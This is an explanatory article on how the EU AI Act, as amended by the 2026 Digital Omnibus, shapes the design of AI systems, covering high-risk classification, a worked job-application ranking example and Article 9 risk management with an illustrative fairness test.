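# How the EU AI Act shapes the design of AI systems for safety, security and lawfulness

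## What the Act covers, whom it binds and when

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, adopted it in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a short list of AI practices, sets design requirements for systems in sensitive settings such as hiring, policing and medicine, and places separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. The Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes it as the first comprehensive legal framework for AI anywhere. In July 2026 the legislators postponed the design requirements, which are a large part of the Act, and as of December 2026 no company has to meet them yet.

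### The product-safety model

The Act takes its structure from EU product-safety law, which also covers toys, lifts and medical devices. Legislators write short "essential requirements" that set out what a product must achieve, with little detail on how to achieve it. Standards bodies supply the technical detail. The manufacturer then tests the product, compiles the evidence, signs a declaration that the product conforms and attaches the CE mark. National market surveillance authorities check products once they are on sale.

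For AI, the provider takes the manufacturer's role. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name. Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements. Some systems also need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this work. According to a recital of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act, biometric systems are currently the only ones that involve such a body among the uses the Act lists by name. For the other listed uses, such as exam marking and credit scoring, providers assess their own systems. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, a European technical standard written at the Commission's request, is legally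 presumed to have met the requirements the standard covers.

Once a system is on the market, the authorities can inspect its documentation, data sets and source code, request corrections and impose penalties, as the European Commission explains in *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*.

This model is harder to apply to AI. An engineer can load a lift with weights and see whether the cable holds. But the AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and there is no comparable test for whether a scoring system treats people fairly enough, so someone has to decide what to measure before the system can be certified.

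### Systems, models and roles

Most of the Act regulates AI systems. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the full amended text, in which Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and works out from its input how to produce a result, such as a prediction, recommendation, decision or piece of content. A model is the trained component inside a system. For example, a company that adds an interface, instructions and filters to a large language model and sells the result as a customer-service assistant has made a system from a model. The Act places duties directly on a model's developer only if the model is general-purpose, meaning that it can competently do a wide range of tasks and be built into many different systems.

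The deployer is the organisation or person that uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool is a deployer, while one that builds a tool for its own use is both provider and deployer. Most design duties fall on the provider. A company that turns somebody else's product into a high-risk system becomes the provider of that system under Article 25. The original provider must then share documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not make that change.

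A system's category under the Act depends largely on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Because sales material counts, one sentence on a website can move a product into a stricter category. Even if the provider states a narrow purpose, it must also consider misuse that it could reasonably foresee.

The Act binds any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also binds providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes and systems developed solely for scientific research. It also excludes research and testing before a system's release, except for tests in real-world conditions. Free and open-source systems are exempt unless they are high-risk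 or fall under the Act's bans or transparency duties.

### The categories

Article 5 prohibits certain practices altogether. The European Commission counts nine. Eight have been illegal since February 2025:

- manipulation or deception that causes significant harm
- exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability
- social scoring
- predicting crime from a person's profile alone
- scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases
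- inferring emotions at work or in education
- sorting people by biometric data to deduce traits such as race or sexual orientation
- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions

The ninth, which concerns AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026.

High-risk systems are legal but must meet the Act's design requirements. A system can be high-risk for two reasons. The first is that it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already regulates and that needs third-party assessment, such as certain medical devices. The second is that its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

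Article 50 sets transparency duties for systems such as chatbots, which must make clear to people that they are dealing with AI, and for generators of synthetic images, audio, video and text. A high-risk system can also be subject to these duties.

The Act imposes no specific design duties on other AI systems, which the Commission considers to be the majority. Providers and deployers of any AI system must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, though since the 2026 amendment they need not guarantee a particular level.

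The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, based on what a model can do, because no single use defines it. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because of systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale harm such models could cause. Both sets of rules apply when a company builds a high-risk system on another company's model. Article 25 then requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the system's provider needs to comply.

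### The high-risk requirements

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements that engineers will have to build to:

- **Article 9, risk management:** the provider identifies, evaluates and reduces risks to health, safety and fundamental rights over the system's whole life.
- **Article 10, data:** training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, and the provider must examine them for bias.
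- **Article 11, technical documentation:** before release, the provider compiles a file that demonstrates compliance, and keeps it up to date.
- **Article 12, record-keeping:** the system must be able to log events automatically.
- **Article 13, information for deployers:** deployers must get instructions and enough transparency to interpret the output and use it properly.
- **Article 14, human oversight:** people must be able to understand, override and stop the system while it is in use.
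- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** the system must reach an "appropriate" level of each and hold it throughout its life.

None of these articles sets a maximum error rate. Article 9 instead requires the provider to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds in advance, suited to the system's intended purpose, and to test against them. Until standards narrow the choice, providers largely set their own thresholds. No single error rate could suit both an exam-marking tool and a system that dispatches ambulances. But this leaves the Act's text specifying what engineers must consider, without specifying how well a system must perform.

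### The 2026 amendment and the timetable

The requirements for the uses in Annex III were due to apply on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them in what became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council took its decision on 29 June, and both signed the regulation on 8 July. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May as the adoption date, but the June dates come from the European Parliament and Council's own text. According to the law firm Cooley, the regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

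The dates below follow the amended Articles 111 and 113 and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What starts to apply | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, the first eight bans | In application |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models | In application |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of these, of the bans and of the model duties | In application |
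| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban; marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market before August 2026 | In application |
| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | To come |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for the uses in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) | To come |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) | To come |

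Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as the journalist Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The legislators gave two main reasons for the delay, and there is good evidence for both. One was that standards were late. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, and they missed both dates. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament briefing, they had published only one standard, on quality management. The Act can work without standards, since Article 17 allows for providers who show compliance by other means, but the amending regulation's recitals stress that companies would have had to spend far more to comply without standards or guidance.

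Many member states also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming their national authorities. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight of the 27 states, according to Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, found in June 2026 that nine states had designated both required authorities, twelve had made partial progress and six had named none. On 6 August the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) that Denmark still had no national supervisor. The delays also weaken duties that already apply, such as bans, in countries where no one has the job of enforcing them.

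Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that providers released before the relevant date in 2027 or 2028 from the requirements, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers the type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit in time can go on selling identical ones. Companies therefore have some reason to release early and then leave the design alone, although that is hard with software that needs regular updates.

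Public authorities are the exception. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems for these authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes. This deadline is better read as ending the relief for old systems, without giving new ones extra time. It appears in a paragraph about systems released before the high-risk rules apply, within an article about systems already on the market. On that reading, a benefits-eligibility tool that first reaches the market in 2028 must comply from the start. Cooley's summary, however, gives the 2030 date for all high-risk systems for public authorities. AI components of the large-scale EU databases in Annex X, which include those for borders, visas and policing, must comply by 31 December 2030 if the components were in place before 2 August 2027.

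Besides moving dates, the amendment added the ninth ban, narrowed the definition of a safety component, and gave mid-sized companies some of the concessions that small ones already had. It also widened the supervisory role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models and some systems built on them. The high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding rules into EU machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

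### Fines

The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It is €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, including those of providers and deployers of high-risk systems once those duties apply, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3%.

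For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the ceilings for the first two kinds of breach are therefore €140 million and €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the ceiling is the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover, not the higher, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €700,000 for a prohibited practice. Mid-sized companies get the same treatment, except for prohibited practices. The AI Office can also impose daily penalty payments on companies it supervises until they cooperate or comply.

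### Compliance, safety and lawfulness

A system can be safe, compliant with the Act or lawful under other laws without being all three.

A system can break the Act without endangering anyone. The provider of an excellent exam-marking tool breaches Article 16 if it leaves its contact address off the product and its documentation, though the omission does not affect the marking. A system can also comply with the Act and still endanger people. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, and it leaves the provider to judge, in the first instance, whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An emergency-call system may meet every threshold its provider set and still send an ambulance to the wrong caller first. Article 20 treats non-conformity and risk separately. One paragraph obliges the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall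 a system that does not conform, and another obliges it to investigate immediately when it learns that a system presents a risk.

A system that complies with the Act may still be unlawful under other laws. Article 2 leaves EU data protection, consumer protection and product-safety law in force, and Article 5 does the same for prohibitions elsewhere in EU law. Member states may also keep or introduce rules on AI at work that protect employees better than the Act does. National labour law could therefore forbid an employer to use a staff-monitoring system that meets all the requirements of Articles 9 to 15.

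## Deciding whether a system is high-risk

Articles 9 to 15 bind a provider only if its system is high-risk. The provider makes that decision itself, before release, and the authorities can check it afterwards. For an AI system that Article 5 does not ban, the decision has four steps:

1. Is the system a safety component of a product that falls under the EU laws in Annex I, or is it such a product itself? And do those laws require a third-party assessment of the product? If both answers are yes, the system is high-risk.
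2. If not, does its intended purpose include a use listed in Annex III? If it does not, the system is not high-risk.
3. If it does, does the system profile people? If so, it is high-risk.
4. If there is no profiling, is the system's task one of the four limited kinds in Article 6(3)? If so, the system is exempt, though the provider must document that conclusion and register the system. If not, it is high-risk.

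The official guidance on these steps was still a draft in the autumn of 2026. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, about three months later than expected, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*. The consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But market surveillance authorities will probably use it as their starting point, so a provider that disagrees with it will need strong, documented arguments.

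### AI inside regulated products

Annex I lists laws that cover products such as toys, lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, cars and aircraft. An AI component of such a product is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them.

The European Commission illustrates this with household gas appliances. An AI system that optimises combustion to save energy is a safety component if a fault in it could release carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire. A system that only learns when the household wants heating is not a safety component, because a fault would at worst leave the house cold or raise the bill. Engineers therefore need a failure analysis as well as the product brief to classify a component. The analysis needs to cover wrong, late and missing outputs and what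 the appliance does after each. On the Commission's reasoning, adding a mechanical cut-off that works regardless of the AI's output might take the AI out of the high-risk category, and would also make the appliance safer.

The European Parliament and Council narrowed the definition modestly in July 2026. The new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control, but Article 6(1b) brings back any whose failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission's draft quotes the old definition but had already placed most comfort and efficiency functions outside it. The clearest change may concern property. The general definition still covers failures that endanger property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. An optimisation component that could ruin goods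 without hurting anyone therefore seems to fall outside the category, although the two provisions fit together awkwardly.

Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid third-party assessment by a notified body if it follows harmonised standards. The Commission considers that taking this option does not change the AI system's class, because the product law still requires closer scrutiny than ordinary self-assessment. The 2026 amendment adds one exception. A product does not meet the third-party assessment condition if it needs outside assessment only because of risks, such as radio interference, that do not affect health or safety.

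The amendment moved machinery into Section B of Annex I, so the design requirements will apply to manufacturers through machinery law, as will the duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after release and incident reporting. Manufacturers must still classify their safety components under Article 6(1). A clear example is a vision system that stops a factory robot when someone enters its cell. Until AI standards exist under machinery law, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

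Products in Section A, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, stay directly under the Act, but by 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 can be reduced for their makers because product law already protects people equally well or better. The overall level of protection must not fall, and the systems remain high-risk. For now, a medical-device team cannot know which of its overlapping duties will be reduced.

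### Listed uses and the job-application tool

Annex III is an exhaustive list, although the Commission can add or remove uses under certain conditions. Point 4(a) covers AI for recruiting or selecting people, including placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

Suppose an employer hiring many people receives 10,000 applications, 2,000 of them from qualified applicants. A software company sells it a tool that compares each CV with the job description, scores every applicant and shows recruiters a ranked list. This version is high-risk. The European Commission describes almost the same product in its draft, where the tool produces outputs such as "top 5 candidates" and recruiters are free to overrule them.

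The recruiters' freedom does not affect the classification because it does not change the tool's purpose. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from being high-risk, so a provider cannot avoid the classification by adding a human reviewer. That seems right when there are 10,000 applications, because recruiters who start at the top of the list may never open most of the files, in which case the score determines which applicants get any human attention.

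The ranking tool also profiles people. Under EU data protection law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Grouping people by age or sex alone does not necessarily count. Scoring applicants for suitability is clearly profiling, so the tool's provider cannot use the Article 6(3) exemption, even if it describes the task as minor.

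### The exemption for limited tasks

A system with a listed use is exempt if it does no profiling and its task fits at least one of these descriptions:

- a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate files
- improving the result of a completed human activity, such as polishing a text someone has drafted
- detecting patterns or deviations in past human decisions, such as inconsistent grading by a teacher, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a human properly reviews them
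- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing documents

The Commission interprets all four exceptions narrowly because they depart from rules that protect fundamental rights. The system must not materially influence the decision. But once a task fits one of the exceptions, there is no separate test of how much harm the system could do.

The second version of the job-application tool only puts all 10,000 CVs into the same layout and sorts degrees into standard categories. It doesn't score anyone, so it is very likely exempt. The Commission's examples of exempt systems include one that organises the information in CVs into a database for recruiters to search. In its draft, the Commission calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks. Both exemptions can apply when the work comes before the assessment, so the provider would do well to cite both in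 its file.

The tool loses the exemption if it starts marking CVs as more or less useful, or hides some of them. Search tools are harder to classify. The draft exempts a searchable CV database but treats a sourcing tool as high-risk if it takes recruiters' criteria, such as years of experience, and returns a shortlist, even though a database with a good filter does much the same thing. A company also cannot avoid the high-risk category by splitting a ranking product into modules that look harmless separately. If the parts together materially influence decisions about individuals, the Commission assesses them as one system, and it applies the same approach to AI agents that carry out linked steps.

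An exempt tool can still cause harm. If the reformatter dropped a required certificate from one CV in 50, about 40 of the 2,000 qualified applicants would look unqualified, and the Act would not require the provider to test for that error.

The provider must write down its assessment before release, stating the system's intended purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which exemption applies and why, and why the system does no profiling. The provider must also register the system in a public EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the required entry but kept the duty to register, which the European Parliament and Council call crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. The Commission encourages buyers to look systems up in the database. An authority that disagrees with an exemption can order the provider to comply with the high-risk requirements, and can impose penalties if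 the provider misclassified the system to get around them. These rules start to apply in December 2027, together with the requirements for listed uses.

### Intended purpose as a design decision

In the third version, the employer pastes the CVs into a general chatbot in batches and asks for the 200 best candidates. It now performs the same task as the ranking tool, but whether its provider has sold a high-risk system depends mainly on how the provider described the chatbot.

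The European Commission determines a chatbot's intended purpose by reading its instructions, contracts, usage policy, advertising and technical documentation together. If they present the chatbot as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission takes its intended purpose to include those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. The chatbot would then be high-risk from the day of release, even if nobody ever used it to rank job applicants. A ban on recruitment uses in the terms of service would not change this if the product page showed a recruiter comparing CVs with the chatbot. If the provider clearly excludes recruitment in all of these materials, the chatbot is not high-risk on that basis, and an employer that uses it to rank applicants may itself become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. The Commission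 is preparing separate guidelines on when that happens.

A provider could challenge this reading. The Act bases intended purpose on what the provider has "specified" in its materials, so a provider that never mentions hiring can argue that it did not specify that use. The reply is that vague marketing would then be the easiest way to avoid the Act. That is a strong policy argument, but the Act's wording supports it less clearly, and the Court of Justice may have to decide.

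Intended purpose is partly an engineering choice. A company that wants its CV reformatter to remain exempt can leave out scores and list search results alphabetically. A chatbot maker that rules out ranking job applicants in writing can back this up by having the chatbot decline to do it. For a tool that does rank applicants, the stated purpose also determines how much testing the provider must do, because the high-risk requirements apply in light of that purpose. A tool sold for warehouse jobs in one country needs evidence about a much narrower group of applicants than one sold for any job anywhere in the EU.

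Changing only the description of a system costs a vendor less than changing the system. The vendor can delete recruitment from its website, leave the capability in place and keep earning money from customers who rank applicants anyway. If the exclusion holds up, the provider's duties may fall on the employer, which is less able to make the system safer because it has no access to the training data and cannot retrain the model. The employer would also have no claim to the vendor's documentation under Article 25, because the vendor forbade changing the system to a high-risk use.

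The Commission's insistence on consistent materials makes this harder to get away with. But the provider classifies the system from documents and foreseeable uses, before anyone can observe how customers use it. An authority that reads only the paperwork could easily miss that a product is used much more broadly than the documents describe.

### How practitioners and online checkers cope

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied how people without legal training classify AI systems. They turned the rules into a web questionnaire with definitions and examples, and tested it with 78 employees of one company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven classified one of their own AI projects while researchers watched over a shared screen. The other 67 worked alone while the software logged their clicks, then filled in a survey.

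Twenty-one of those 67 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine named the question about Annex I and third-party assessment, which takes detailed knowledge of up to 20 product laws to answer properly. The observed group had trouble with the term "safety component", partly because machinery law defines it differently. Several participants also misread the question about banned practices, thinking of ways someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for. Only half of those who answered the follow-up question felt confident using the tool without help.

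These figures measure difficulty and confidence, not accuracy, so they don't show how often people misclassify systems. The participants also had a purpose-built tool, and people working from the text alone might well struggle more. But the researchers collected their data before February 2025, and the Commission's draft examples and the new safety-component wording now address some of the same confusions. Nobody has yet tested whether they help.

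Many companies will turn to free online compliance checkers. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026), Tao, Kahraman and colleagues found 45 of these in September 2025 and selected 12 for study, including the Commission's own. They then ran six scenarios, one of them a provider of CV-screening software, through the eight checkers that use questionnaires, producing 48 reports.

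The reports usually included a risk level and a list of duties, but many did not establish whether the user was a provider or a deployer, which is the most important question for the employer with the chatbot. The checkers covered risk classification more consistently than data governance, robustness or cybersecurity, and their advice often repeated the legal duty without naming a concrete next step. Tao and colleagues conclude that the tools are useful only for early orientation and may create a false sense of compliance. The test scenarios were mostly clear-cut, such as a spam filter or a customer-service chatbot. Borderline products, such as a searchable CV database, would be a harder test. Any checker not updated since July 2026 will also have the old definition of a safety component.

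### Errors in both directions

If a provider wrongly treats the ranking tool as exempt, it escapes the Act's duties to examine its data for bias, build in logging and design for human oversight. Nobody has to count how many of the 2,000 qualified applicants are ranked too low for a recruiter to see. Equality and data protection law still apply, but a rejected applicant may struggle to use them if the provider never produced the evidence.

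Wrongly classifying a system as high-risk costs money and can also make people less safe. A small company that makes this mistake with a CV reformatter will spend engineering time on oversight measures for a tool that does not assess applicants. If it withdraws the product instead, recruiters may start pasting CVs into a chatbot, which is worse for the applicants.

The product rules can discourage safety features even when the provider classifies the system correctly. If a manufacturer adds an AI system to a gas boiler to detect dangerous combustion, the system's purpose makes it a safety component, and it is high-risk if the boiler needs third-party assessment. A manufacturer that leaves the detector out avoids the duties for high-risk systems. The exemption for narrow tasks does not apply to the detector, since it covers only the uses in Annex III.

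## Managing risk during development

Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a risk management system, in practice a documented routine for finding risks and dealing with them. The requirement applies to listed uses such as recruitment from 2 December 2027.

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Article 9, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke sets out, spreads the steps over several paragraphs, but together they form a loop:

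1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate those risks, and any that arise from foreseeable misuse.
3. Adopt measures against them.
4. Test the system, before release at the latest, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance.
5. Judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.
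6. After release, look for further risks in data from actual use, and go round again.

The provider of a tool for sorting job applications should expect some recruiters to misuse it by rejecting everyone below a certain score without opening their files. The Act is loosely worded on whether the provider must take measures against such misuse. Article 9(2)(d) requires measures against the risks of intended use and does not mention misuse, while Article 9(5) covers every risk the provider has identified and evaluated. A provider that did nothing about misuse would be relying on the weaker interpretation of the Act.

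Providers must address risks in a set order, starting by eliminating or reducing them through design as far as technically feasible. For risks they cannot eliminate, they add controls where appropriate. They also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training, taking account of how much those deployers are likely to know. This order makes sense because a design change affects every case and doesn't depend on somebody reading a warning and acting on it.

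The Commission's original proposal would have made providers reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable, especially on a narrow reading. A provider can nearly always reduce risk further, if only by not selling the system. The final text's "technically feasible" is easier to work with, but the text doesn't specify whether cost counts. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes borrowing the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable" from safety regulation, which lets a company stop when a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. Article 9 does not apply yet, so no court has ruled on that reading.

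### One hazard of the job-application tool

Suppose the ranking tool has learned from past hiring decisions to prefer unbroken careers, so a long gap in a CV lowers the score. Women take more parental leave than men, so this preference could be indirect sex discrimination. It also disadvantages people who stopped working for a time because of illness.

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, list discrimination and unfair exclusion among the risks of scoring applicants. They developed compliance questions with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo and suggest evidence to keep for each kind of question. Their suggested ablation test suits these risks well. The provider removes one attribute from a CV and checks whether the score changes.

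Say the test confirms the problem. The provider then runs the tool on 10,000 test applications, including 2,000 from qualified people, of whom 400 have had a career break of at least a year. It expects recruiters to read the top 2,500 files. With these invented figures, the record might look like this:

| Step | Entry in the file |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A career break of a year or more lowers the score |
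| Harm | Qualified applicants lose a fair chance of an interview; possible indirect sex discrimination |
| Foreseeable misuse | Recruiters reject everyone outside the top 2,500 unread |
| Threshold, set before testing | The share of qualified applicants in the top 2,500 must differ by less than 10 percentage points between those with and without a break, with 95% confidence |
| First test | Without a break: 1,280 of 1,600 (80%). With a break: 200 of 400 (50%). Fail |
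| Design change | Remove dates from the data used for scoring; count total time worked |
| Control | Show recruiters a random sample of files from below the top 2,500 |
| Information | State the remaining gap, and the cut-off used in testing, in the instructions |
| Second test | Without a break: 1,280 of 1,600 (80%). With a break: 300 of 400 (75%). The 95% confidence interval for the gap reaches about 9.7 points. Pass |
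| Remaining risk | About 20 qualified applicants miss the top 2,500 because of the gap. The head of product accepts this and gives reasons |
| After release | Repeat the comparison on real applications; reopen the entry if the gap grows |

The provider has to set the threshold before measuring the gap, because a provider that already knew the gap was five points could easily decide that ten was acceptable. The pass is also narrow, because with only 400 career-break applicants in the test, the provider cannot rule out a gap almost twice as large as the one it measured.

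The design change also has a drawback, because without dates the tool cannot distinguish last year's experience from experience gained 20 years ago, which matters in some jobs. Under Article 9(4), providers must consider how their measures interact, and they should record conflicts like this one. The entry also covers only one hazard. After the fix, 420 of the 2,000 qualified applicants still fall outside the top 2,500 for various reasons, and the provider must take them into account when it judges the overall risk.

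If the recruitment tool runs on another company's closed language model, the provider can still alter CVs and see how the scores change. But Punzi and colleagues point out that it cannot analyse the model's internals to find out which features drive the scores. Their full toolkit has 94 checklist items and 488 questions, covering Articles 9 to 15 and the required contents of the technical documentation. They have not yet measured whether answering the questions makes a recruitment system fairer.

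### Which risks the Act names

Article 9 requires providers to identify risks but names none that are specific to AI. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) reviewed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to find the AI-specific risks it implies. They split Articles 8 to 15 into 111 statements and kept the 87 that imposed a duty of their own on companies, discarding the rest, such as permissions and tasks for the Commission. Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research then decided whether each statement mainly addressed an AI-specific source of risk, prescribed a process or required documentation. Their votes counted for more when they were more confident.

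Only 27 of the 87 requirements, or 31%, directly addressed an AI-specific source of risk. Another 40, including all 18 in Article 9, prescribed processes, and the remaining 20 required documentation. The raters described the risks behind 44 requirements, including some in the process and documentation groups, and the researchers merged these descriptions into a list of 40 sources of risk. These include unrepresentative data, data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and automation bias (people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output).

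The paper's proportions are less certain than their decimal places imply. The raters agreed least on the most important category, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and one pair scored only 0.46. All four raters worked at the same institution, and they used the Act as it stood before the July 2026 amendment.

According to Schnitzer and colleagues, the requirements do not explicitly address explainability, emergent behaviour (abilities or tendencies that nobody designed) or distribution shift, where the data a system receives in use differ from its training data. The claim about explainability is doubtful, because their own list includes output that people cannot interpret. Distribution shift arguably falls under the general duty of robustness, although no article names it. A risk missing from the list can still fall under Article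 9.

The list is useful as a minimum, but it is too general to replace knowledge of the field. The career-break problem would come under "harmful data bias", but an engineer reading those words would need to know something about hiring to think of checking career breaks.

### Fundamental rights and acceptable risk

The Act is modelled on product safety law, which deals mostly with physical harms. This makes it harder to judge whether a residual risk such as 20 wrongly rejected applicants is acceptable. Almada and Petit (2025) warn in *The EU AI Act* that combining product safety with fundamental rights can fail if the structural differences between the two legal traditions are ignored.

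One difficulty is measuring the severity of harms to fundamental rights. There is no agreed scale for losing a fair chance at a job or having one's private life monitored. StandICT.eu, a project that supports European standards work, notes that many methods exist for defining acceptable risks to health and safety, but that such methods are lacking for fundamental rights. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), citing the Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds that no other product standards under the EU's common framework have had to incorporate fundamental rights, so the bodies that assess conformity are also new to assessing them.

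The other difficulty is deciding how much harm may remain. A boiler manufacturer can defend a very small probability of failure, but an applicant who lost her chance because of maternity leave will not be satisfied to hear that the gap was under ten points. The IACL-AIDC Blog's *The EU AI Act* argues that product rules settle in advance what a company must do, whereas the content of rights is worked out afterwards in individual cases. This is largely right but overstates the contrast, because EU equality law allows an employer to justify a criterion that puts women at a disadvantage if it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. Courts therefore accept some disparities, but the employer must justify them, and meeting a pass mark that the company chose itself is not enough.

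*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) argues that risk measurement and fundamental rights can be reconciled. It suggests an ordinal scale, which ranks harms from less to more severe without giving them units. Courts already make such comparisons when they decide that one right outweighs another in a particular case. For such a scale, a provider could borrow criteria from Article 7 of the Act. Under that article, when the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, it must look at how intense the harm is, how many people it could affect, how dependent they are on the outcome and whether anyone can reverse it.

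Gasiola and colleagues also advise against relying on expected risk alone, which is the sum of each harm's probability multiplied by its severity. By this measure, a one-in-10,000 chance of a harm with severity 1,000 scores 0.1, the same as a one-in-ten chance of a harm with severity 1. They prefer to assess severity first and then probability. They find the same order in the Act, which bans some practices no matter how rarely they would cause harm.

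This answers the first difficulty better than the second. A ranking can show that losing a job opportunity is worse than having a phone number misread, but not how many misread numbers would be as bad as one lost opportunity. Because ranks cannot sensibly be added up, assessing the overall remaining risk under Article 9 still requires judgement. To decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, Gasiola and colleagues propose weighing the harm against the system's purpose and the cost of regulation, and they acknowledge that the choice of method is political.

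They also worry about "risk hacking", where providers choose whichever interpretation makes their risk look small. In the example, the chance that the gap keeps any particular career-break applicant out of the top 2,500 is about 5%, but the chance that it keeps out at least one is close to 100%. A provider could report either figure, or test very few CVs. If it tested ten qualified CVs with career breaks and the tool misplaced none, it could report a probability of zero, although a true rate as high as 26% would be compatible with that result at 95% confidence.

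The draft European standard on risk management, prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels, according to the extracts in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*. The draft counts an interference with a fundamental right as a harm even if the person suffers no loss or never finds out, as with covert surveillance. Providers need not express severity as a number. The draft also distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to limit on certain conditions. It is hard to see how any foreseeable interference with an absolute right could count as an acceptable residual risk. For qualified rights, the provider needs a justification, and an annex gives guidance on setting the criteria. Publication is planned for March 2027.

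Until then, and probably afterwards, much depends on how well providers understand rights. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) found that providers were generally aware of risks to privacy, data protection and non-discrimination, but that many did not consider other rights. The ranking tool, for example, might affect freedom of association if it lowers the score of a CV that mentions trade union work. The findings rest on 38 interviews in five countries, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*, so they do not show how common this weakness is.

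### The deployer's assessment

Some risks depend on choices that the provider does not make. The ranking tool passed its test on the assumption that recruiters would read 2,500 files. Nobody knows how large the career-break gap would be if an employer read only the top 500.

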